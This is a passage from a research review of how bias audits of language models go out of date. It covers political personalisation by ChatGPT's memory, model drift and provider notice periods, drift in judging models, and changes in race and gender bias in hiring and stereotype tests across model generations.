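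*What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) provides more realistic evidence because it used real accounts. Princeton researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states in the last days before the midterm elections. A browser extension sent questions from each person's account, such as where the Senate candidates stood on corruption or whom to vote for. It sent each question twice with ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations switched on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 rated the answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), with no indication of which ones had used memory.

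After the researchers subtracted sampling noise, answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, memory moved answers towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations. ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The researchers describe these figures as preliminary.

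The scales in the three studies measure different things, but dividing each shift by the length of its scale gives a rough comparison.

| Study and model | Shift | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Törnberg and Schimmel, GPT-4o, conservative introduction | 0.62 of 4 points | 16% |
| Törnberg and Schimmel, DeepSeek-R1, conservative introduction | 1.99 of 4 points | 50% |
| Fu and colleagues, most responsive models, right-leaning identity | up to 9 of 20 points | 45% |
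| Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT, memory on | about 0.1 of 6 points | 2% |

The laboratory shifts are thus roughly 10 to 30 times as large as the one in real accounts. One likely reason is that the laboratory prompts stated the user's politics, whereas ChatGPT's memory may contain little or nothing about them. Memory may therefore affect some users much more than the average. If it moved the answers by one point for one user in ten and had no effect on the rest, the average would also be 0.1. In one example from the audit, a Democrat in Michigan got a neutral answer (0) with memory off and one that recommended the Democratic candidate (−3) with memory on, though a single pair of answers may differ by chance.

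The questions also differed. Törnberg and Schimmel made models choose between fixed answers to highly partisan questions, where moving one option over can change which party the answer resembles. The Princeton participants mostly asked for information, and a model has less room to adapt to the user when it gives a factual account of a candidate's position than when it gives its own view.

The Princeton figure could also understate personalisation. Even with memory off, a chatbot can often see the user's name and approximate location, so the comparison answers were not fully anonymous. The audit measures what memory adds, while the laboratory studies compare a stated identity with no identity.

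Researchers could help separate these explanations by stating the user's party but asking ordinary election questions. The LLM Election Observatory at MIT, which Abazorius (2026) describes in *Q&A*, has a similar design. Every few days, its researchers ask several chatbots the same election questions while varying the simulated user's party, location and identity.

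## Changes to a model after it has been audited

A bias finding can become outdated when the provider changes the model, even if the prompt, task and user stay the same. The change may be version drift, such as a new safety filter around the same model, or product drift, when another model replaces it. As Facchini points out, an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell the two apart.

Providers acknowledge both version drift and product drift. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) describes the system fingerprint, a code that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and settings behind an answer. The fingerprint changes when OpenAI updates its infrastructure, which "may happen a few times a year". On July 1, 2026, Anthropic redeployed Claude Fable 5 with the same weights and a new safety filter. These are cases of version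 drift. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash is an example of product drift. Google released it on August 13, 2026, and since October 8 has sent all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Changing a model's settings can affect its behaviour as much as changing its weights. For *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford trained versions of a small Qwen model on medical advice, varying how much of it was subtly harmful. When the models reasoned before answering, they behaved like a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of their training advice was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same models behaved worse the more harmful advice they had been trained on. A provider that changes the default amount of reasoning could alter a bias finding in the same way, though Kaplan did not study racial or political bias.

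### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI offered these as separate snapshots, so the study shows how much a model can differ from its replacement three months later, but not that a fixed snapshot changes.

The March version of GPT-4 answered 97.6% of 1,506 opinion-poll questions, but the June version answered 22.1%, so a political score for the June version would rest on less than a quarter of the questionnaire. In one case, the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. GPT-3.5 still answered almost every question, but 27% of its answers changed between versions. Sampling noise explains a small part of that difference, since running its March version twice changed 2.8% of answers and running its June version twice changed 7.0%.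 The researchers did not report whether the new answers were further left or right, so GPT-3.5's overall lean may have stayed the same.

Some of the largest changes had more to do with the prompt than with ability. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, because the June version did not follow the request and usually answered "No". Without the request, accuracy fell only from 59.6% to 51.0%. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran without editing also fell, from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code. After the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June programs worked, more than in March. A bias score could also rise or fall for superficial reasons, for instance if a new version adds explanations that the scoring software cannot read.

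### One audit, repeated over 13 months

Facchini tested whether a bias finding survives such changes by spreading the 248,400 calls about startup founders over three dates: September 14, 2025, September 14, 2026, and five weeks later. In each call, a model from OpenAI, Google, DeepSeek, Mistral or Anthropic played a venture capitalist, read a startup pitch, and decided whether to invest and how much, in euros.

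The pitch was about 60 words long and described an AI tool for learning languages. The only details it gave about the founder were name, pronouns and university. Facchini used 36 names, with three women's and three men's names for each of six groups: White American, Latinx, French, Han Chinese, Kurdish and Roma. The university was either an elite one (Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua) or a less prestigious one in the same country (Utah, Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology). Pairing each name with each university gave 216 founders. In each run, a model assessed every founder 25 times, for a total of 5,400 calls.

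The main measure is the elite-education premium, which is the average investment in graduates of the elite universities minus the average investment in the others, with a rejection counted as zero euros. Facchini examines how long a measurement of this premium stays accurate and does not claim that the premium is unfair, since investors may have good reasons to value a Harvard degree. The premium may also be larger than it would be for a real application, because the pitch contained so little other information.

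### The same snapshot a year later

Of the four models tested in September 2025, only the dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available to Facchini a year later. The prompts were identical, and the model invested in every founder both times, so only the amounts invested could differ. The table gives the effects as Cohen's d, comparing each group of names with White American names, and Chinese and British universities with American ones.

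| Advantage for | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite education | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| Han Chinese names | 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Kurdish names | 0.16 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| Latinx names | 0.09 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| Roma names | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Chinese universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |
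| British universities | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.05 |

The pattern of all nine effects changed significantly between September 2025 and September 2026 (joint test, p = 0.005). It is harder to establish which effects changed. The fall in the elite premium and the disappearance of the French advantage both remain significant after the Holm correction if only the calls are treated as random, but no single change does if the names are also treated as a sample.

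The evidence of a change is therefore strong for these 36 names, especially the French ones. The stricter test could reliably detect only changes of at least 0.18 in the elite premium, so its failure to confirm a drop of 0.10 is not evidence that the premium stayed the same.

The elite premium fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. Most of the fall came from the American universities, where the advantage of a Harvard graduate over a Utah graduate shrank from 29,269 to 17,629 euros. The gaps for the British and Chinese pairs barely changed. Facchini looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs confirmation.

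The cause of the change is unknown. OpenAI may have changed how it serves the model, or replaced it with a different model under the same name. Facchini's software did not log which model answered in 2025, and OpenAI's usage history no longer goes back that far, so the only evidence that the first run used gpt-4.1 is the code that requested it.

### Changes within five weeks

To see how much the results vary over a shorter time, Facchini repeated the audit in October 2026 on five models from September, with the same code and settings.

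| Model | Elite premium (d), September 2026 | Elite premium (d), October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.71 | 0.88 |

Facchini calculates that GPT-4.1's elite premium changed ten times as much over the year as over the five weeks. This ratio exaggerates the contrast because the five-week change happened to be tiny. Judging by the width of the confidence interval, sampling noise alone would typically make two runs of an unchanged model differ by about 0.04. The yearly drop of 0.10 is two to three times that. The advantage for women moved by the same amount in five weeks as in the year, so there is no sign that it drifted.

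Claude's rise is the best-supported change in the table, and it remains significant after correction even if the names are treated as a sample. Its premium almost doubled, from about 37,000 to 71,000 euros. The model name, the settings and the identifier returned with each answer were unchanged. Claude offered exactly 420,000 euros in 28.2% of the October answers, compared with 4.7% in September. The service also became faster during the October run, with the first five rounds taking 48 minutes and the other twenty taking 18, but it is not known whether this was related to the answers.

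GPT-5.6 Sol's premium halved, but this change is less certain because it does not hold up when the names are treated as a sample. Within the September run, the premium rose from 0.27 in the first half to 0.42 in the second, so Facchini attributes the later fall to instability in the model rather than drift.

One repeat per model is too few to show how much a premium normally varies between runs, or whether Claude's rise was a lasting change. Two newer models changed more in five weeks than GPT-4.1 did in a year, which weakens the case that GPT-4.1 drifted. However, GPT-4.1's two results from 2026 agree closely, as we would expect if it had changed once and then stayed the same. The cause of these changes matters little to someone who relies on a single audit, because an auditor who tested GPT-5.6 Sol once would have reported either 0.34 or 0.17, depending on the date.

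### What the successors inherited

Facchini also compared each of the four models from 2025 with a newer one from the same provider. The table shows the elite premium as Cohen's d and in euros.

| Earlier model and successor | d, earlier | d, successor | Euros, earlier | Euros, successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.37 | 0.34 | 12,966 | 24,987 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.42 | 0.41 | 32,141 | 21,051 |
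| DeepSeek-V3.1 → DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 0.24 | 0.77 | 31,421 | 75,055 |
| Mistral Large 2411 → Mistral Large 2512 | 0.23 | 0.51 | 24,084 | 19,691 |

Whether a premium grew can depend on whether it is measured in euros or in standard deviations (d). Mistral's d more than doubled even though the gap in euros fell, because the standard deviation of its investments dropped from 106,000 to 39,000 euros. For OpenAI's models, the gap in euros nearly doubled while d fell slightly.

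DeepSeek's bias also changed form. The earlier model funded elite graduates 7 percentage points more often than the others, but among the founders it funded, elite graduates received 30,435 euros more. The successor funded about 91% of elite graduates and 57% of the others, a gap of 33 points, while the gap in amounts among funded founders shrank to 9,403 euros. An auditor who measured only the amounts that funded founders received would have concluded that the bias had fallen by more than two thirds.

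The overall pattern of nine effects differed between the earlier model and its successor in all four pairs. The change in the elite premium remained significant after correction only for DeepSeek. Part of that change may not be due to the new model, because Facchini tested the earlier versions from Google, DeepSeek and Mistral in 2025 and their successors a year later. Only OpenAI's two models were tested on the same day, and the difference in their elite premium could be due to chance.

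The sign of the premium was much more stable than its size or form. The premium was positive in all 16 runs, which covered ten models, and d ranged from 0.17 to 0.88. Women also had an advantage in every run, from 0.07 for Mistral Large 2411 to 0.54 for DeepSeek-V4 Pro.

In October 2026, to check that this did not depend on one pitch, Facchini gave six models five more pitches, for products such as bookkeeping software and a physiotherapy app. Including the original pitch, the elite premium was positive in 35 of the 36 combinations of model and pitch. It was positive and significant after correction in 33, and the other three all came from GPT-5.6 Sol. The size again varied widely. Across the six pitches, Claude's largest premium was 1.6 times its smallest, and Mistral's was 2.7 times. All models received the pitches in the same order, so some of this variation may come from changes during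 the run.

Facchini concludes that the bias is shared by a whole class of models and persists, but that the evidence applies to only one model, and only until the provider changes it. The claim that the bias is shared and persistent is well supported for elite education but less certain for other biases. Facchini chose the elite education premium as a test case because it was large and present in every model, and developed the theory after collecting the data from both Septembers. The October test of the six pitches is better evidence because Facchini had predicted the direction beforehand. Smaller effects may not persist. The French advantage disappeared from GPT-4.1 within a year, and the results for origin rest on only three names per gender in each group. In 13 of the 16 runs, leaving out a single name was enough to reverse at least one of the small effects of origin.

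### How much notice providers give

Since 2023, New York City has required employers to commission independent bias audits of automated hiring tools, and an audit can serve as evidence for up to a year. Facchini examined whether providers give enough warning of changes to their models for such a rule to work, using 43 passages from the documentation, policies and contracts of six companies. One of them, Together AI, hosted the DeepSeek models.

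| Company | Notice promised before retirement | Notice given for the audited model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months |
| Google | None stated for stable models | 3.5 months |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks | Not known |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Not yet retired |

All of these periods are shorter than a year, and the two companies that could be checked against a promise each gave half the notice they had promised. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* page already promised at least six months' notice, except where safety or compliance requires a faster timeline. On October 14, OpenAI announced that it would shut down GPT-4.1 three months later, on January 14, 2027. Facchini found no stated reason for the shorter notice.

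The promises are also not binding. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model, and every contract lets the company change or discontinue its service. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation but not in its commercial terms. Of the six companies, only Anthropic promises without restriction that a fixed name keeps the same model, but that promise doesn't cover infrastructure, routing, safety filters or default settings. One person coded all the passages with help from a language model, so some may be misclassified, though the notice periods are easy to check.

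A customer who follows a provider's advice can still end up with an unexpected model. When Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on June 1, 2026, it recommended Gemini 3.5 Flash as one of two replacements. Four months later, it began sending requests for Gemini 3.5 Flash to Gemini 3.6 Flash. An employer who switched to Gemini 3.5 Flash in June and changed nothing since has used three models this year. Google lists the redirect in its changelog, but according to Facchini, there is no sign of it in the model's responses.

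The successor that a researcher tests may not be the one that customers adopt. Facchini compared GPT-4.1 with GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI now recommends GPT-6 Luna to users of GPT-4.1. A model can also leave ChatGPT while remaining available in the API. OpenAI (2026) announced on January 29 that it would remove GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on February 13, but made no change to the API at the time. When Facchini repeated the audit in September, GPT-4.1 had been gone from ChatGPT for seven months.

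Facchini recommends that auditors use fixed versions, record which model answered each request, and repeat the audit whenever a provider announces a retirement or redirect. These steps would detect most product drift, but they would have missed Claude's change because the identifier in its responses stayed the same. Auditors therefore also need to repeat the audit at regular intervals.

### When the judging model changes

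Facchini's software could read the decision and the amount directly from each answer. Some audits instead rely on another model to judge the answers, and providers change and retire those judging models too. A chatbot may then seem to have changed when only the judging model is different.

In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured how large this effect can be. Twelve models scored 977 practice essays for a Brazilian national school exam from 0 to 1,000. Each model scored every essay three times with the same instructions. The table shows how the average score changed from one version of a judging model to the next.

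| Change of judging model | Change in average score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Amazon Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All five shifts were larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet first became more lenient and then much stricter, so researchers cannot assume that newer judges are harsher. The correlation with human scores was almost the same for Sonnet 4.5 (0.51) and Sonnet 4.6 (0.53), so checking only the correlation would have missed the 133-point drop. A stricter measure of agreement with the human scores, which also penalises differences in level, changed clearly in four of the five comparisons, although Sunkavalli had expected it to stay the same. Since all the models ran on one commercial platform, some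 of the shifts may come from the way it served them.

Absolute scores are most at risk when the judging model changes. Suppose a judging model rates a chatbot's political comments at −2 (left of centre) in 2025, and a newer version rates the next year's comments at −1. The chatbot may have moved towards the centre, or the new judge may rate everything one point further right. A paired audit is safer because a shift that affects every text equally cancels out, but a change in how widely the judge spreads its scores does not. Sunkavalli found that the judges compressed the scale on two of four sets of English essays, rating weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. If a new judge compresses the scale more than the old one, the measured gap between groups will shrink along with all the other differences.

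The best protection is to keep the old answers and have the same judge score them together with the new ones. As Kaplan points out, a judge's errors cancel out only if they are the same before and after. This is possible only while the judge is still available, and Sunkavalli lost access to Claude Sonnet 4 halfway through the study. Researchers can also have each new version of a judge score a fixed set of texts. In Sunkavalli's simulations, 20 essays detected each of the four larger shifts at least 86% of the time, while the 19-point shift required about 100. Recalibrating both versions of Claude Sonnet against 100 human-scored essays removed the false 133-point decline on average, leaving an error of at most 13 points in 95% of cases.

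## Race and gender bias across model generations

In the startup audit, the preference for elite universities persisted across every change of model. Race and gender biases have been less stable, and in some hiring tests they have changed direction. One reason is that these biases can come from two stages of training, which developers can change separately.

### What each stage of training contributes

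In pre-training, a model learns the patterns in the text it is trained to predict. If most sentences about nurses continue with "she", a model that predicts them well must give "she" a high probability after "The nurse said that". Post-training can weaken this pattern, hide it behind refusals, or add a new bias if the people who rank answers consistently prefer one kind of answer.

A new model can end up with the same bias as its predecessor through pretraining or post-training. Developers reuse much of their training text from one model to the next, and different companies draw on overlapping parts of the web. Developers may also reward similar answers in post-training.

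*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) measured how bias in OpenAI's models changed with reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards preferred answers. The researchers sent the same requests under different user names, and GPT-4o judged whether the difference between two answers reinforced a harmful stereotype. Before reinforcement learning, GPT-4o mini answered "What is 44:4" with a remark about adults and infants for Melissa, and one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms for Anthony. The finished model answered 11 to both. Overall, gender bias was roughly 3 to 12 times smaller in the finished models. GPT-4o's ratings of gender stereotypes correlated with human ratings at 0.86, but its ratings of racial stereotypes were less reliable, with correlations of 0.34 to 0.75.

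Elbouanani and colleagues compared base models, which are only pre-trained, with versions also trained to follow instructions. Both kinds favoured the same groups of politicians, countries and companies, which suggests that these biases come from pre-training. The instruction-tuned models had smaller biases, but how much smaller is unclear because the paper gives the same two figures (0.346 and 0.432) for the size of the bias and for its variation between languages.

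### Stereotypes that return under a forced choice

Jeong and colleagues tested whether instruction tuning removes stereotypes or only makes models decline to answer. They used BBQ, which offers "unknown" as an answer. In two of Google's Gemma models, instruction tuning turned more than half of the biased answers to questions that contained no clue to the answer into "unknown". The bias score of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.6 to 1.4.

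In the smaller Llama 3.2 3B, the score rose from 12.0 to 15.7, even though the tuned model answered "unknown" more often. Most of the answers that "unknown" replaced had gone against the stereotype. Suppose a base model gives 60 stereotyped answers and 40 opposite ones, and tuning replaces 20 of the stereotyped answers and 30 of the opposite ones with "unknown". Only 40 stereotyped answers remain, but they make up 80% of the answers that name a person, and the BBQ score rises from 20 to 30.

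When the researchers used UnQover, which has no "unknown" option, stereotyped preferences reappeared, especially in small models. They also found that the internal activity of base and tuned models was very similar, with matching layers scoring 0.94 to 0.99 out of 1 on average. They conclude that tuning suppresses stereotypes instead of removing them. The forced choices are better evidence for this than the similarity scores, which cover everything a model represents about a prompt and so could stay high even if tuning had removed one particular association.

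Tests of Meta's Llama models support the same conclusion. In *D2.4 Report on Benchmarking and Analysis*, Karanikolopoulos, Papadakos and colleagues gave successive versions sentences from CrowS-Pairs, a set of stereotypes about race, gender, age and other features. The models had to complete each sentence with either a stereotyped option or its opposite. The researchers presented the two options in both orders and counted only consistent choices. The table shows how many of those choices followed the stereotype.

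| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version | Unusable answers from the tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 91% | – | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B | 83% | 74% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83% | 86% | 31% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | not tested | 79% | 2% |

The tuned Llama 2 never gave a usable answer, so an auditor could not have measured its stereotypes this way. Later tuned versions answered far more often, and their choices were nearly as stereotyped as the base models' choices. On BBQ, which allows the answer "unknown", the tuned versions of Llama 3 70B and Llama 3.1 70B both had bias scores within one point of zero.

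These percentages probably overstate prejudice, because the instruction to choose the "most logical" completion may lead a model to choose the most familiar one. They also cover different questions for each model, since models chose consistently on only 23% to 66% of the questions. The small changes between Llama 3, 3.1 and 3.3 are therefore weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

### Fourteen models as hiring managers

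The best-known evidence that a bias has changed direction comes from Gao and colleagues. They used about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each, or 24,024 pairs per model. For gender, they tested 48,048 pairs on all the models except Grok. The table shows the acceptance rate in the race audit and the gaps in percentage points, with positive gaps favouring White applicants or men.

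| Model | Released | Accepted | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 2023 | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | 25% | −0.35* | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 48% | −0.61 | −1.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 52% | −0.16* | −0.53 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2025 | 40% | −0.37 | −0.03* |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2025 | 13% | −0.16* | −0.68 |
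| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 44% | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2025 | 46% | −0.70 | −0.41 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2025 | 58% | −0.40 | – |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 2026 | 49% | −1.04 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | 78% | −0.14* | +0.11* |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2026 | 53% | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero. (The paper dates Claude Haiku 4.5 to 2024, but Anthropic released it in October 2025.)

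GPT-3.5-turbo accepted only the White applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant in 443. Its gap was larger than the 1.6-point gap economists had measured among human employers at 108 large American companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine favoured Black applicants, though the gaps for Gemini and Grok would not be significant after correcting for 14 tests. Ten of the 12 later models in the gender audit favoured women, though Gemma's tiny gap would not be significant after correction either.

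Among OpenAI's models, GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants, GPT-4o mini favoured Black applicants, and GPT-5.4 mini showed no clear gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that post-training first overcorrected the original bias and then became more precise. But three models are not enough to establish this pattern, and GLM-5.1, the newest model in the audit, has the second-largest gap in favour of Black applicants.

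They also report that models that favour Black applicants tend to favour women, and see this as a sign of a common cause in post-training. But this pattern depends entirely on GPT-3.5-turbo. The correlation between the racial and gender gaps is 0.31 across all 13 models with figures for both, and −0.07 when GPT-3.5-turbo is excluded. Claude 3 Haiku has by far the largest gap in favour of women but no clear racial gap, while Llama 3.1 8B has the largest racial gap and only a modest gender gap.

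The audit used a single prompt and one-word answers at temperature 0, without reasoning. Longer prompts with realistic details about an employer have produced much larger gaps in other models. GPT-OSS 120B accepted 13% of applicants in the race audit and 45% in the gender audit, though the prompt and job advertisements were the same. The difference is unexplained, but something other than the names must have changed, and its effect on the acceptance rate was many times larger than any gap in the table.

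### Did the bias reverse between generations?

The claim of a reversal between generations depends on one model from 2023, and other tests of GPT-3.5 have given different results. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (Iso, Pezeshkpour and colleagues, 2025) had 12 models rate from 1 to 10 how well a résumé fitted a job, and found almost no effect of race or gender in GPT-3.5-turbo. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier test in which GPT-3.5 was biased against men in healthcare, finance and construction.

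GPT-3.5 has therefore favoured men in one hiring test, women in another and neither in a third. The studies may have tested different versions, since several have been called "GPT-3.5". The comparison by Gao and colleagues is still informative because all of their models received the same prompt, and only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White applicants and men. Eloundou and colleagues also found that it was the most stereotyped of six OpenAI models. When users asked for a story, its net rate of harmful gender stereotypes was above 2%, compared with less than 1% for the other five. There is good evidence that GPT-3.5-turbo differs from its successors, but only weak evidence that models from 2023 in general favoured White men.

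Iso and colleagues' results for other early models are hard to interpret. Llama 1 showed gender bias in about 60% of 40 occupations and racial bias in about 80%, while Llama 3 and 3.1 showed almost none. The Yi models also improved, but bias persisted in three versions of Mistral 7B. However, Llama 1 was barely better than chance at telling suitable résumés from unsuitable ones, so some of its apparent bias may be noise, especially as there were only ten résumés per occupation. The statistical method also sets weak effects to exactly zero, so a newer model with a result of zero may still have a small bias.

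### Bias that fell and then rose again

In *When LLMs Imagine People*, Cao, Thomas and Acuna Agost (2026) gave 12 models a task with no right answer, which was to "brainstorm 20 diverse user profiles", each with a name, gender, ethnicity, sexual orientation, social class, education, occupation and main interest. They collected 10,000 profiles per model and measured how strongly each of the first four features was associated with each of the last four.

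Their measure is based on Cramér's V:

V = √(χ² ÷ (n × m)),

where n is the number of profiles and m is the number of categories in the feature with fewer categories, minus 1. To calculate χ², the researcher takes the difference between the actual and expected number of profiles in each cell of a table, squares it, divides by the expected number and adds up the results. Suppose a model invents 100 women, of whom 30 are engineers and 70 are teachers, and 100 men, of whom 70 are engineers and 30 are teachers. With no association, each cell would hold 50 profiles. So χ² = 4 × 20² ÷ 50 = 32, and V = √(32 ÷ 200) = 0.4.

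Cao and colleagues then rescale V so that features with different numbers of categories are comparable. On the new scale, values above 0.66 count as high and values above 1 as very high. The table shows the averages for five successive OpenAI models.

| Model | All features | Gender | Ethnicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| GPT-4 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
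| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 | 0.73 | 1.06 |

The overall score fell until GPT-4o and then rose above its starting point. After GPT-4o, the scores for names, ethnicity and sexual orientation rose sharply. The score for gender had already risen between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it hardly changed afterwards. A model's size affected its score almost as much as its generation did. GPT-5 nano, the smallest version of GPT-5, scored 0.71, about the same as GPT-4.

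A higher score does not necessarily mean more prejudice, because V does not measure which group gets which jobs. If the women in the example were 70 engineers and 30 teachers, and the men the reverse, V would still be 0.4. A model that responds to the word "diverse" by inventing people who defy stereotypes could score as high as one that follows stereotypes. For example, GPT-3.5 and the GPT-4 models gave IT jobs to an average of 3.7% of lesbian characters, while GPT-5 gave them to 22%. The study shows that the link between identity and occupation became stronger again, but not that GPT-5 treats any group worse than GPT-4o did.

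A newer model was also slightly more biased in the audit of politicians, countries and companies. Elbouanani and colleagues found an average bias of 0.182 in Qwen2.5 and 0.217 in Qwen3 models of the same size. The average rose by about a fifth, but the effect size is very small (Cohen's d = 0.054), and with so many data points even a trivial difference is statistically significant. For financial companies, the newer model was less biased. The main patterns of bias were the same in both versions, which matters more here than the slight increase.

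### Opposite biases in models from the same period

Models released at about the same time can also differ in the direction of their bias. In *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, Bolzoni and Capraro (2026) tested ten models and services, nearly all released between April 2025 and June 2026. In the first experiment, they asked each model to imagine the writer of a childlike sentence such as "My favorit toy is my doll Molly!" In the second, they asked it to rate its agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is acceptable to abuse or torture a woman or a man to prevent a nuclear apocalypse.

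The first two columns of figures show how often a model went against the stereotype, with a non-binary writer counted as half. The last two show the average rating for abuse.

| Model | "Boyish" sentence, girl as writer | "Girlish" sentence, boy as writer | Abuse of a woman | Abuse of a man |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 20% | 16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 9% | 8% | 5.32 | 7.00 |
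| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 28% | 7% | 1.48 | 7.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1% | 31% | 4.87 | 7.00 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 39% | 16% | 4.12 | 4.78 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 10% | 1.04 | 6.10 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 14% | 16% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 4% | 32% | 7.00 | 7.00 |
| Qwen3.6 | 0% | 25% | 1.00 | 7.00 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12% | 12% | 4.79 | 5.06 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Mistral Small 4 attributed "boyish" sentences to girls more often than the reverse. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen showed the opposite pattern. Bolzoni and Capraro did not correct for testing ten models. With a Holm correction of their main tests, only the results for Mistral and Gemini remain significant, and they are in opposite directions.

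The direction of the bias was much more consistent in the moral dilemmas. Six models rated the abuse of a man as significantly more acceptable than the abuse of a woman, and Mistral did the same for torture. The other three gave the same rating every time, so their ratings could not reveal a gap. Claude Fable 5 refused to answer 16 of 50 times when the victim of abuse was a woman and never when it was a man. The models differed in the size of the bias, but none significantly favoured men.

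In 2024, Capraro and a co-author reported that GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o often attributed "boyish" sentences to girls but seldom the reverse. In these experiments, GPT-5.5 no longer shows this asymmetry. The older models also rated abuse of a man as more acceptable than abuse of a woman, but made no such distinction for torture. GPT-5.5 makes the distinction for both, rating the acceptability of torture at 1.22 for a woman and 5.44 for a man.

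The researchers used only one wording for each dilemma and repeated it 50 times. Their tests show that the gaps are not sampling noise, but another wording might produce gaps of a different size.

### More job offers and lower pay

A model can also favour a group in one answer and disadvantage it in another. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* appeared in 2026 but comes from a 2024 master's thesis, so it tests old models (Llama 2, Mistral, Gemini, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4). The researchers paired 120 real résumés with different names or pronouns and asked each model how qualified the person was, whether to hire them and how much to pay them.

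Across all models, women were about 14% more likely than men to get the job, and the models usually rated them as more qualified. But all models except GPT-4 and Gemini tended to offer women less money. The largest of the many gaps measured was in one industry with one version of the prompt, where Mistral offered women 89 cents for every dollar it offered men. Across all industries, the gap was less than 3 cents.

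Both results can be true at once. If a model hires 30% of men at $100,000 and 34.3% of women at $97,000, women are hired more often and the average payment per female applicant is higher ($33,271 compared with $30,000), but each woman hired earns $3,000 less than a man with the same résumé. Hiring more women also doesn't explain the lower pay, because hiring and pay were separate questions. In the pay question, the employer had already found a candidate it was excited to hire.

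A plausible reason is that the model draws on different parts of what it has learned to answer the two questions. Discrimination in hiring is a familiar subject, so post-training may strongly affect a yes-or-no answer about a woman. The model predicts a salary partly from text about what people earn, and women earn less on average. The people who rank answers are also unlikely to notice a 3% gap, since they would have to compare many salaries to see it.

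GPT-4o mini shows a similar contrast between two tasks. It favoured women for interviews in the audit by Gao and colleagues, but Eloundou and colleagues found that in ordinary conversations its answers followed harmful gender stereotypes about ten times as often as they reversed them.

### Overcorrection, known tests and other explanations

Three explanations could account for hiring biases that now favour women or Black applicants. Post-training may have overcorrected an older bias. Developers may have trained their models on well-known bias tests or similar material. Or the preference may come from the pre-training text.

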